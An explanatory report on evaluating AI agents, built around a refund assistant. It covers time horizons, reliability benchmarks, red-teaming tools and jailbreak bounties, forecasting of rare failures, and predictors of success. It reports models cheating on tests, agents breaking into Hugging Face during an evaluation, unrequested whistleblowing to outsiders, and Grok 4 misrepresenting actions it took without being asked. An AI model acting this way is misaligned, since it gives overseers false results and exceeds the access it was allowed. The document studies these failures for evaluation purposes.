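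The harness also matters more in a long job. It controls what stays in the history when the text gets too long, whether a failed tool call runs again, and when the agent has to stop. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated computer networks when the harness condensed the older history and kept what the task still needed. It also cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so that score was a lower limit on what the model could do. The shop only needs to know how the system will perform for its customers, so it should test with the harness and budget they will get.

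### The final state and the path

As with single replies, the tester needs to check both the final state of the shop's records and the transcript. The records would show a $60 refund on order A173 even if the agent had refunded $120, noticed the mistake and taken $60 back, or had opened twenty other customers' orders.

Anthropic also recommends partial credit for long tasks, since an agent that verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit shows a developer where tasks fail, but it shouldn't replace the pass rate, because a customer who has sent back a coat and received no money may be worse off than one whose return never started.

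### Do errors compound?

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and any error ruins the job, it completes an n-step job with probability pⁿ. At 99 percent per step, it completes about 90 percent of ten-step jobs but only about 37 percent of 100-step jobs. To complete 90 percent of 100-step jobs, it would need to get about 99.9 percent of steps right.

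Real agents often do better than this because they notice and repair errors. An agent that has opened the wrong order may see that the customer's name doesn't match and search again. If an agent repairs nine errors in ten, a 1 percent error rate leaves 0.1 percent of steps with a lasting error, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. But the agent can't repair some errors even if it notices them, such as a payment to the wrong person.

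### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. (For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.) An agent then attempts each task, usually six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

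chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β controls how steeply success falls as t grows. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the *50 percent time horizon*. This horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, because agents are usually several times faster than people.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The paper also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

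A shop needs far more than a 50 percent success rate. If an agent has a horizon of 27 hours and β is set to 1 for illustration, the curve gives an 80 percent chance of success on tasks of 6 hours 45 minutes, and a 99 percent chance only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Even the 16-minute figure would be a guess, because the curve has too few adjustable numbers to fit its top and bottom separately. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length. The share of faulty tasks would have to be well under 1 percent, because if 2 percent were impossible, no agent could score 99 percent at any length.

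The 50 percent success rate is an average, so it doesn't show how success is spread over the tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks that take people from 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Simple compounding of risk over time can't explain this. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal error, an agent with that horizon would succeed on all six attempts at no more than about 7 percent of these tasks. Much of the difference must come from the tasks themselves.

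The horizons are also imprecise. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

The shape of the curve causes problems too. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60 percent of tasks of one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used a more flexible curve for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the systems barely increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to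 5 hours.

The trend in time horizons is more robust than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human task times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent.

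None of these figures applies directly to other kinds of work. According to METR's January note, horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, and the suite had no tasks that involved back-and-forth with a person, which is most of what a refund agent does. The November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models had still improved at this task, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

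### Are agents becoming more reliable?

τ-bench is much closer to the shop's problem. A model plays a customer, and the agent has to follow a company's policy while it changes bookings or issues refunds. In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks. On the retail tasks, its pass^8, the chance of succeeding eight times out of eight, was below 25 percent.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. They used τ-bench's airline tasks and GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require browsing the web and working with files. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team kept only the other 26. Agents scored better on these than on all 50, and their confidence matched their results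 more closely, because a faulty answer key makes a correct, confident agent look overconfident.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, then again with paraphrased instructions, altered data formats and tools that failed at random. Most agents handled the broken tools and changed formats well, but many did worse after a paraphrase. Across repeated runs, agents chose similar kinds of action but varied the order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Overall, reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate progress on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

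That conclusion depends heavily on how they define reliability. For a task with success rate p, their consistency score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose an old agent succeeds on 20 percent of attempts at every task and a new one on 80 percent. Both get a consistency score of 0.36, but the chance of five successes in a row (pass^5) is 0.03 percent for the old agent and 33 percent for the new one. The researchers wanted a measure independent of ability, which is useful for finding out what training has failed to improve. A shop choosing an agent cares about both ability and consistency, so it should look at pass^k as well.

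In their safety results, the newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund, so the shop has good reason to keep the payment limit in ordinary code, however capable the model is.

### Passing without doing the task

An agent has more ways to satisfy a grader than a model that only writes. If the refund suite counts closed tickets, an agent can pass by closing tickets without helping anyone. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) defines *cheating* as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected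 more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same harness.

Cheating can greatly change a test result. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's estimated time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once METR's reviewers stopped counting successes that came from cheating. There is no neutral way to score such runs. Suppose an agent succeeds honestly in 60 of 100 runs, cheats in 20 and fails in 20. Its pass rate is 80 percent if cheating counts as success, 60 percent if it counts as failure and 75 percent if the tester leaves those runs out. Counting cheating as failure suits a shop, which wants honest work, but it may understate what the agent could have done if the shortcut had not been there.

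Models differ in how often they cheat, and METR believes that the prompts in a harness can also affect the rate. The shop should therefore look for cheating in runs with its own prompts and harness.

METR uses models and keyword searches to flag runs that may involve cheating, and several people then review them. Graders can also wrongly penalise agents that follow instructions. Anthropic describes tasks in METR's suite where the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. Claude followed the instructions and lost marks, while models that ignored the stated goal did better.

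### Tests that affect the outside world

An agent's actions during a test can have effects outside it, whereas a bad reply in a test harms nobody. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, another company's platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published that August, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

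OpenAI then built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is strong evidence of improvement on the kind of failure that the July incident exposed. How low we can infer the new model's true rate to be depends on the number of trials, and a test modelled on one incident may miss other kinds of overreach.

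The shop can borrow the idea of an impossible task by asking the agent to refund an order that doesn't exist, or by setting the payment tool to reject every request. The agent should then report the problem or pass the case to an employee. If it instead issues the refund under another customer's order, the developer has found a serious fault.

Such a test should never touch the real payment system, so the developer connects the agent to simulated tools and blocks its access to everything else. The July agents were also supposed to be isolated, which is a reason to test the barriers before relying on them. After each trial, the grader should check every record the agent could have changed against a copy made beforehand. A grader that checks only order A173 will miss a refund on A137.

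## How are rare and serious failures found, and how often will they occur?

By the rule of three, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure to show that a failure affects fewer than one conversation in a million. Few developers can run that many trials, so developers look for rare and serious failures by *red-teaming*, which means deliberately searching for inputs on which the system fails. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy.

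A red-teamer uses each reply to decide what to try next, whereas a fixed evaluation suite tests a sample of inputs chosen in advance. By adapting to the replies, a red-teamer can find a failure in a few hundred messages that a million random ones would miss. For example, if the refund assistant refuses to honour Dave's supposed promise of $120, the red-teamer might add more detail about Dave or repeat the claim after ten friendly turns about the weather.

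But a search doesn't measure how often failures will occur. Suppose the 400th message gets the assistant to promise $1,200 for the coat. This proves that the assistant can break its rule, and the developer can add the message to the suite. It does not mean that the assistant will promise $1,200 to one customer in 400, because the search used earlier replies to choose its messages and customers don't. Customers might never write anything like that message, or somebody might post it online and thousands might copy it.

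A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that some message would get the assistant to promise more than $1,000. If a search has a 90 percent chance of finding such a message when one exists, and it finds none, the chance that one exists falls to about 9 percent. If the search has only a 10 percent chance of finding one, the chance falls only to about 47 percent. So the fact that a system withstood a month of attacks means little without some idea of how good the attackers were.

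### Human red teams

Companies often pay outsiders to attack their systems. Anthropic did this with a prototype of its *classifiers*, separate models that screen Claude's inputs and outputs. This prototype was meant to block dangerous scientific knowledge. The testers were looking for a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. According to MediaPost, about 182 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single one that worked on all ten forbidden questions.

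In February 2025, Anthropic opened a similar challenge to the public for a week. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats. Four teams won a total of $55,000, and one of them passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak.

The first contest tested a prototype and had ten questions instead of eight, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, the second contest's result is a reason not to treat the 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak as proof that none could be found.

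### Automated red teams

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues had one language model write questions intended to draw bad replies from another, while a classifier picked out the offensive replies. Most automated red teams now work in a loop:

1. A model proposes a scenario, such as a customer who claims that an employee promised a full refund.
2. The software runs the system under test on it.
3. A grader scores the result, preferably on a scale, so that a near miss scores higher than a firm refusal.
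4. The model changes the scenario in light of the score and tries again.

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, applies this idea to whole conversations. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a plain-language description of what to investigate. An *auditor* model makes a plan, writes the system prompt, plays the user, and invents tools and their results. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores each transcript on qualities such as deception and sycophancy, and people read the most worrying transcripts.

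Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. In some scenarios, a model had a routine task, such as summarising documents, at a fictional organisation whose files contained evidence of wrongdoing. Some models tried to report the wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. These attempts were much less common when the system prompt gave the model less freedom to act, and less common when the organisation's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing.

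Some models tried to report even harmless acts that the scenario presented as wrongdoing, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following familiar story patterns more than trying to prevent harm. A fixed test suite could have measured this behaviour only if someone had already thought to test for it.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. Two auditor models each ran every seed on each model under test, and three judges scored the resulting 362 transcripts per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when questioned.

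These scores allow comparisons between models, but they are not failure rates. For example, a model might lie whenever a scenario gives it a reason to, and never otherwise. If 10 of 111 seeds give it a reason, it lies in 9 percent of the scenarios. If 35 of the 70 new seeds also give it a reason, the figure rises to 25 percent of all 181, although the model is the same. Anthropic calls the share of seeds that could bring out a given behaviour largely arbitrary.

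A search can also fail if its scenarios are implausible, because capable models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave more cautiously. Petri 2.0 therefore uses another model to check what the auditor writes and send back anything unrealistic for rewriting. Together, this check and more realistic seeds produced a median reduction of 47 percent in the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested.

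In the more realistic scenarios, however, several models took fewer actions on their own initiative. Researchers who read the transcripts concluded that this was probably because some models missed the opportunities for bad behaviour, which the new scenarios hid among mundane material. A low score can therefore mean that a model missed these opportunities rather than that it is safer.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how hard it is to tell Petri's conversations from real ones. When they gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments, its *realism win rate* rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. The rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly, so the less realistic audits had produced about the same result, at least for this behaviour.

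Anthropic, which has handed Petri to the non-profit Meridian Labs, says the tool's third version can run a model with the system prompt and harness it will be deployed with. This is the version to use for the refund assistant, because an auditor that made up its own shop would be testing a different system.

Petri searches broadly for anything that might go wrong. Bloom, a companion tool, generates many scenarios for one behaviour chosen by the researcher and measures how often and how severely that behaviour occurs. The paper *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports results for four behaviours in 16 models. The tool's scores correlated strongly with human judgements and reliably separated ordinary models from ones trained to misbehave.

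A shop could use Petri to discover that its assistant sometimes confirms promises that customers have invented, then use Bloom to measure how often it does so in scenarios that a model wrote. If the assistant confirms 8 percent of the invented promises in those scenarios, the shop still needs to know how many real customers invent promises before it can estimate how often the failure will occur.

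Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains models called *investigator agents* to write prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour. Training lets an agent learn from thousands of earlier attempts, instead of only those in its current conversation.

### How strong is the search?

One way to judge a search is to compare it with another on the same target. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a method that could find jailbreaks of its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives the result, published that October. The company compared its automated system with the bounties it had run between April 20 and September 11, using the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, which made 24 pairs of question and classifier. The system beat the best human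 submission on 23 pairs and matched it on the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

Anthropic ran both sides of this comparison and judged the results itself. The 24 pairs are also weaker evidence than 24 unrelated tests, because they repeat eight questions on related classifiers. Still, 23 wins and no losses is a lopsided result.

智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Anvil system, describes one of the human bounties, in which testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak on one of the eight questions and weaker ones on three more. Anvil's results suggest that the human search was too weak to support the conclusion that the safeguards were sound on the remaining four.

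The same report describes a test in which Anvil found its first substantial leak of a model's reasoning after 435 requests, compared with about 102,200 for human experts. The number of requests is only part of the effort, because an automated attacker may do a lot of computing between requests. The comparison also doesn't show how much Anvil misses, and a better system might outperform it by a similar margin.

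Another way to test a search is to plant a fault and see whether the searchers find it. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits could catch models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company overtly. A model that hid its sabotage would be harder to catch, so this result shows only that the audits meet a minimum standard.

The shop can do the same with little effort. The developer adds a secret line to a copy of the system prompt, such as an instruction to give a full refund to anyone who mentions a birthday, and gives this copy to the red team. If the team finds nine out of ten faults planted this way, the developer has some basis for the "nine times in ten" in the earlier calculation. The estimate will be too high if real faults are harder to find than planted ones. They may well be, because the developer can only plant faults they can think of.

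### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

To estimate a failure rate, the developer has to go back to sampling. A sample with no failures is still useful, because its messages can differ in how likely they were to get a bad reply. One might have had a 1 in 10,000 chance and another a 1 in 10 billion chance. Jones and colleagues use these differences to forecast failures in a much larger number of conversations.

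Their method relies on the elicitation probability p(x), the chance that input x produces the behaviour. It has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of inputs, typically 100 to 1,000, and estimate p(x) for each one.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises but spreads out the tiny probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line through them, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the share of inputs that score at least as high on the other.
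4. Extend the line to inputs too rare to appear in the sample.

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics used to estimate, for example, the height of a flood that happens once in a thousand years. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, which gives a straight line on these axes. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one input in n reaches or exceeds. The line then amounts to:

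−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

The fit determines the positive constants C and k. If we write the probability as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in n shrinks the exponent by the same proportion.

The first step is the hardest in practice. A few hundred runs of the system are too few to measure a probability of one in a million. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead chose one specific bad output and multiplied the probabilities of its tokens, which takes a single pass through the model. For the refund assistant, the output might be "Yes, we'll refund you $1,200." This method requires access to the token probabilities. It also leaves out every other way of making the same promise, so it underestimates the probability of the behaviour as a whole.

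### A worked example

At 1,000 customers a day, the shop would need almost three years to reach a million conversations. Suppose instead that a software company sells the refund assistant to thousands of shops. The company takes a random sample of 1,000 messages and estimates the probability that each leads to a promise to refund at least ten times the correct amount. None of the actual replies contains such a promise. The tenth-riskiest message has an estimated probability of 1 in 100 million, or 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest has 1 in a million, or 10⁻⁶.

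About one message in 100 is as risky as the first of these, and about one in 1,000 is as risky as the second. So a tenfold increase in n shrank the exponent by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be 4.5 for one message in 10,000 and about 2.5 for one in a million. (Jones and colleagues would fit the line to the top ten messages, not two.)

The expected number of failures is the number of conversations times the average of p(x) over all messages, including the rare ones. With this pattern, the average is about 3 in 100 million:

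| Conversations | Probability for the riskiest message | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 0.003% |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 100 million | 1 in 27 | 3 | 95% |

The company would probably see no such promise in its first million conversations and about three in 100 million. About 96 percent of the expected failures come from the riskiest 0.1 percent of messages, and a sample of 1,000 messages contains about one of these. If the company averaged the probabilities in its sample, its estimate would usually be many times too low.

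The forecast depends heavily on those few top messages. If the riskiest one had a probability of 1 in 400,000 instead of 1 in a million, the expected number of failures in 100 million conversations would be about 12. At 1 in 2.5 million, it would be 0.7. Another random sample of 1,000 messages could easily produce a difference this large, so the company should repeat the calculation on several samples and report the range.

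### How accurate are the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. Using two Claude models and their base models, they made forecasts from small samples of these requests and checked them against much larger samples. They compared their method with a *log-normal* forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the sample instead of a line to the ten highest.

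They report the average errors in powers of ten. The table converts them into the factor by which a forecast was typically too high or too low:

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest input | 50 | 250 |
| Share of inputs above a risk threshold, from samples of 1,000 | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from samples of 1,000 | 20 | 320 |

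The log-normal method does so badly on the second quantity because the 990 ordinary inputs determine the shape of its curve, and they give little information about the few dangerous ones. It also underestimated the riskiest input 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-tail method. Underestimates are worse than overestimates here because they make a system seem safer than it is.

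The average error was a factor of 50, but the extreme-tail forecast for the riskiest input was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. So the method is usually roughly right but sometimes very wrong, and a developer has no obvious way of telling which. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to be made.

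They also ran a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which any reply with useful instructions counted. The test required at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests per substance. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average, and were right 75 percent of the time about whether it would exceed one half.

Another experiment replaced requests with system prompts. A company that provides a model can't read every prompt that developers will write for it, and one of them might cause behaviour that nobody intended. The researchers had a model write 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. The forecast for the worst system prompt was off by 0.05 on average. Developers need forecasts for the questions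 where no prompt in the sample had made the bad answer the more likely one. On those questions the error was 0.14, only slightly better than the log-normal method's 0.18. A model's choice between two options may also differ from what it does when it is free to act.

The forecasts can also help a red team plan its search. With a fixed budget, a tester might have to choose between 50,000 attacks from a cheap model and 5,000 from a better one that costs ten times as much. Jones and colleagues forecast which choice would find the riskier input. They were right in 63 percent of 223 comparisons, compared with 54 percent for always giving the more common answer. When the choice made more than a 100-fold difference, they were right 79 percent of the time.

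### When future inputs differ from the sample

All of these forecasts assume that future inputs come from the same population as the sample. Jones and colleagues met this assumption by drawing both from one large set, which a single model had written from a single instruction for each substance. Real customers' messages are much more varied. Suppose one message in 100,000 includes an old email from the shop, and the assistant treats any figure in that email as a promise. A sample of 1,000 messages will almost certainly contain no such email, and a line fitted to the other messages gives no information about this failure.

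Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many inputs as they had sampled, because checking longer forecasts would have required too many resources. They noticed a slight tendency to overestimate the risk, which grew as forecasts extended further beyond the sample. They expect the method to work for larger numbers, but the worked example above goes from 1,000 messages to 100 million, a factor of 100,000. Its last row is therefore outside the range they tested, even if the population of messages doesn't change.

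The assumption fails completely for people who adapt. A customer who gets a refusal can revise the message, which is the same step that makes an automated red team effective. A customer can also resend the same message. If it has a 1 in 340 chance of getting the promise, someone who sends it 1,000 times has about a 95 percent chance of getting the promise at least once, but the forecast counted that message only once.

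Red-teaming covers some of what the forecast leaves out, because it doesn't depend on a sample of past customers. But Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to ever occur in use, and can miss common ones if it doesn't try the inputs that cause them. The software company would therefore benefit from using both, with a forecast for its ordinary customers and a red team for the few who try to get $1,200 for a coat.

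The company can also keep the forecast up to date after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real inputs as they arrive. If the riskiest message in June had a 1 in a million chance of producing a bad promise and the riskiest in July had a 1 in 2,000 chance, with about the same number of messages each month, the company has a warning before any customer has received a bad promise. New kinds of message also enter the calculation as soon as customers send them.

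## Can success or failure on a given input be predicted without running the system?

A forecast of three bad promises in 100 million conversations can't be used to identify which messages will lead to them. If the shop could pick out the risky messages in advance, it could send those to an employee and leave the rest to the assistant. The prediction might come from a person, from a separate program trained on past results, from the model's own estimate, or from numbers inside the model.

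Any of these methods has to beat the simplest alternative, predicting the average success rate for every input. If the refund assistant passes 90 of 100 test cases, "90 percent" is a fair prediction for a randomly chosen message, but it doesn't show which messages are more likely to fail.

Suppose that 20 of the 100 cases involve upset customers, and that the assistant passes 12 of those and 78 of the other 80. Someone who knows only whether the customer is upset can predict a 60 percent chance of success for the first group and 97.5 percent for the second. One way to measure the gain is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The score falls from 0.09 for the constant guess to 0.0675 for these predictions.

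Another measure is *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Sheng and Lu used in their unsuccessful search for a universal warning sign of regressions. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The constant guess scores 0.5 and the two-group prediction scores 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so a predictor can score well even if all its probabilities are too high. A predictor is *calibrated* if the messages it gives a 60 percent chance of success succeed about 60 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

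Sampling limits how accurate any of these methods can be. If the assistant offers a forbidden voucher in half its replies to a certain message, the best possible prediction for that message is a 50 percent chance of failure.

### People

Someone who tries a few questions on a model and then decides what else to trust it with is generalising from a small sample. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

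For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, but the changes they did make followed a pattern. A small language model trained on the judgements predicted whether an estimate would change with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a prediction based only on whether the first answer was right.

The pattern sometimes misled people. Llama 2 70B worked out which position a footballer was playing after several swaps, but failed on an almost identical puzzle. People who saw the correct answer became more confident that it would solve the second one. A shop manager who watches the assistant offer $60 for the coat might likewise assume that it can handle an order with two coats and a gift card.

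Vafa and colleagues then used their trained model to simulate people's expectations and scored how well these matched the performance of eight language models. GPT-4 did best for a user who would rely on any answer more likely to be right than wrong. It did worst for a user who demanded 99 percent confidence, scoring 0.379 against 0.392 for the much weaker Alpaca. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence.

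That gap is small for a test with 500 pairs of questions. At the 99 percent threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the wrong answers. For both GPT-4 and Alpaca, the figures imply that people would have given those answers roughly a 60 percent chance of being right. The evidence that people are overconfident about wrong answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that larger models make this worse. The models are also old now, and people have had time to learn more about where language models fail.

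In a 2024 forecasting challenge by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, people who tried to predict GPT-4's performance only marginally beat random guesses, according to *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025).

### Predictors trained on past results

A program can learn from thousands of results, far more than a manager will ever read. An *assessor* is a separate model that predicts how well a system will do on an input. The basic method has four steps:

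1. Run the system on a large set of test cases and record which ones it passes.
2. Convert each input into an *embedding*, a list of numbers designed so that similar texts get similar lists.
3. Train a classifier to turn these numbers into a probability of success.
4. Check its predictions on cases that played no part in the training.

After that, the assessor needs only the text of a new message. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi and colleagues tested how well this works. They trained 12 assessors for each of 41 language models on the models' MMLU-Pro results, using four kinds of embedding and three kinds of classifier. Most of the 492 assessors were only slightly better or worse than guessing, though a few reached an AUROC of about 0.7.

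The researchers also asked how many questions a user could accept while keeping errors below a chosen limit. The user accepts only questions that the assessor rates above some threshold, and raises the threshold until the model answers enough of the accepted questions correctly. The best language model answered 75 percent of all the questions correctly. With an assessor, a user who required 80 percent accuracy could accept a good share of the questions. The share fell sharply at 90 percent and was close to zero above 95 percent. The share was also lower when the assessors had to predict results on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of questions they had not trained on.

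### Scoring what a question demands

An embedding mostly reflects what a text is about, but success may depend more on what the task requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes each question with 18 *demand scales*. These cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as natural science, and features such as how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more". A 19th number records how hard the answer is to guess, since multiple-choice questions allow lucky guesses.

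In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look requires recognising that her belief is now false. The puzzle might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o scored 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks using written rubrics. In the journal version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) compared a sample of these scores with the consensus of five people. The average agreement was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. They then trained a *random forest* for each of 15 language models to predict the model's success from the 19 numbers. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers.

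The table gives the AUROC averaged across models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. To test on new tasks or benchmarks, the researchers left those out of the training data entirely.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand scales | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Language model trained on the question text | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
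| Always guessing the average | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The demand scales did no better than the trained language model on familiar tasks, but kept more of their accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Their predictions were also well calibrated, with an average error of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. Once the questions had scores, training took four seconds per model, compared with 300 GPU hours for the language model.

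The averages hide large differences between models. On new benchmarks, the prediction score fell only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Zhou and colleagues think one reason is that the collection has too few questions hard enough to make the strongest models fail. Today's models are much stronger than o1, so predicting their failures would require harder questions.

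Guessing the overall average is also an easy baseline to beat here, because scores differ widely between benchmarks. GPT-4o answered 98.9 percent of the questions about dates correctly, but only 27.2 percent of those in a chemistry benchmark. An assessor that only recognised which benchmark a question came from would separate many successes from failures on familiar tasks. The shop's messages are nearly all refund requests, so its assessor would have to tell one refund request from another. *PredictaBoard*'s test on a single benchmark is closer to the shop's problem, and its results were much weaker.

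The published scales also measure how much ability a question needs, but the assistant may break its promise rule on a message that needs very little. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding scales for properties such as safety. The shop could write a few of its own, for example to rate how much of the order information is missing or how hard the customer is pushing for more money. It would also have to collect new results whenever it changed the prompt or the model.

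### Asking the model about itself

The easiest approach is to ask the model what it would do. But a sensible answer doesn't prove that the model has special information about itself, since another model might give the same answer. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing a model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions of the same behaviour.

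Researchers asked language models how they would respond to a prompt, with questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers ran the prompt separately to check the answers. At first, the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

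On new sets of prompts, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4 percent of the time, compared with 36.6 percent for Llama predicting GPT-4o. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, its predictions matched the new behaviour more often than the old, although they had given it no examples of predicting the new behaviour.

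The advantage was limited to short outputs. When predicting the length of their response or the sentiment of a film review they would write, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues also asked whether a model would change its answer when a user replied "Are you sure?", which is much closer to what the shop wants to know. Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5 percent of the time, well above the 50 percent baseline, but GPT-4o did at least as well at predicting Llama, with 76.5 percent correct.

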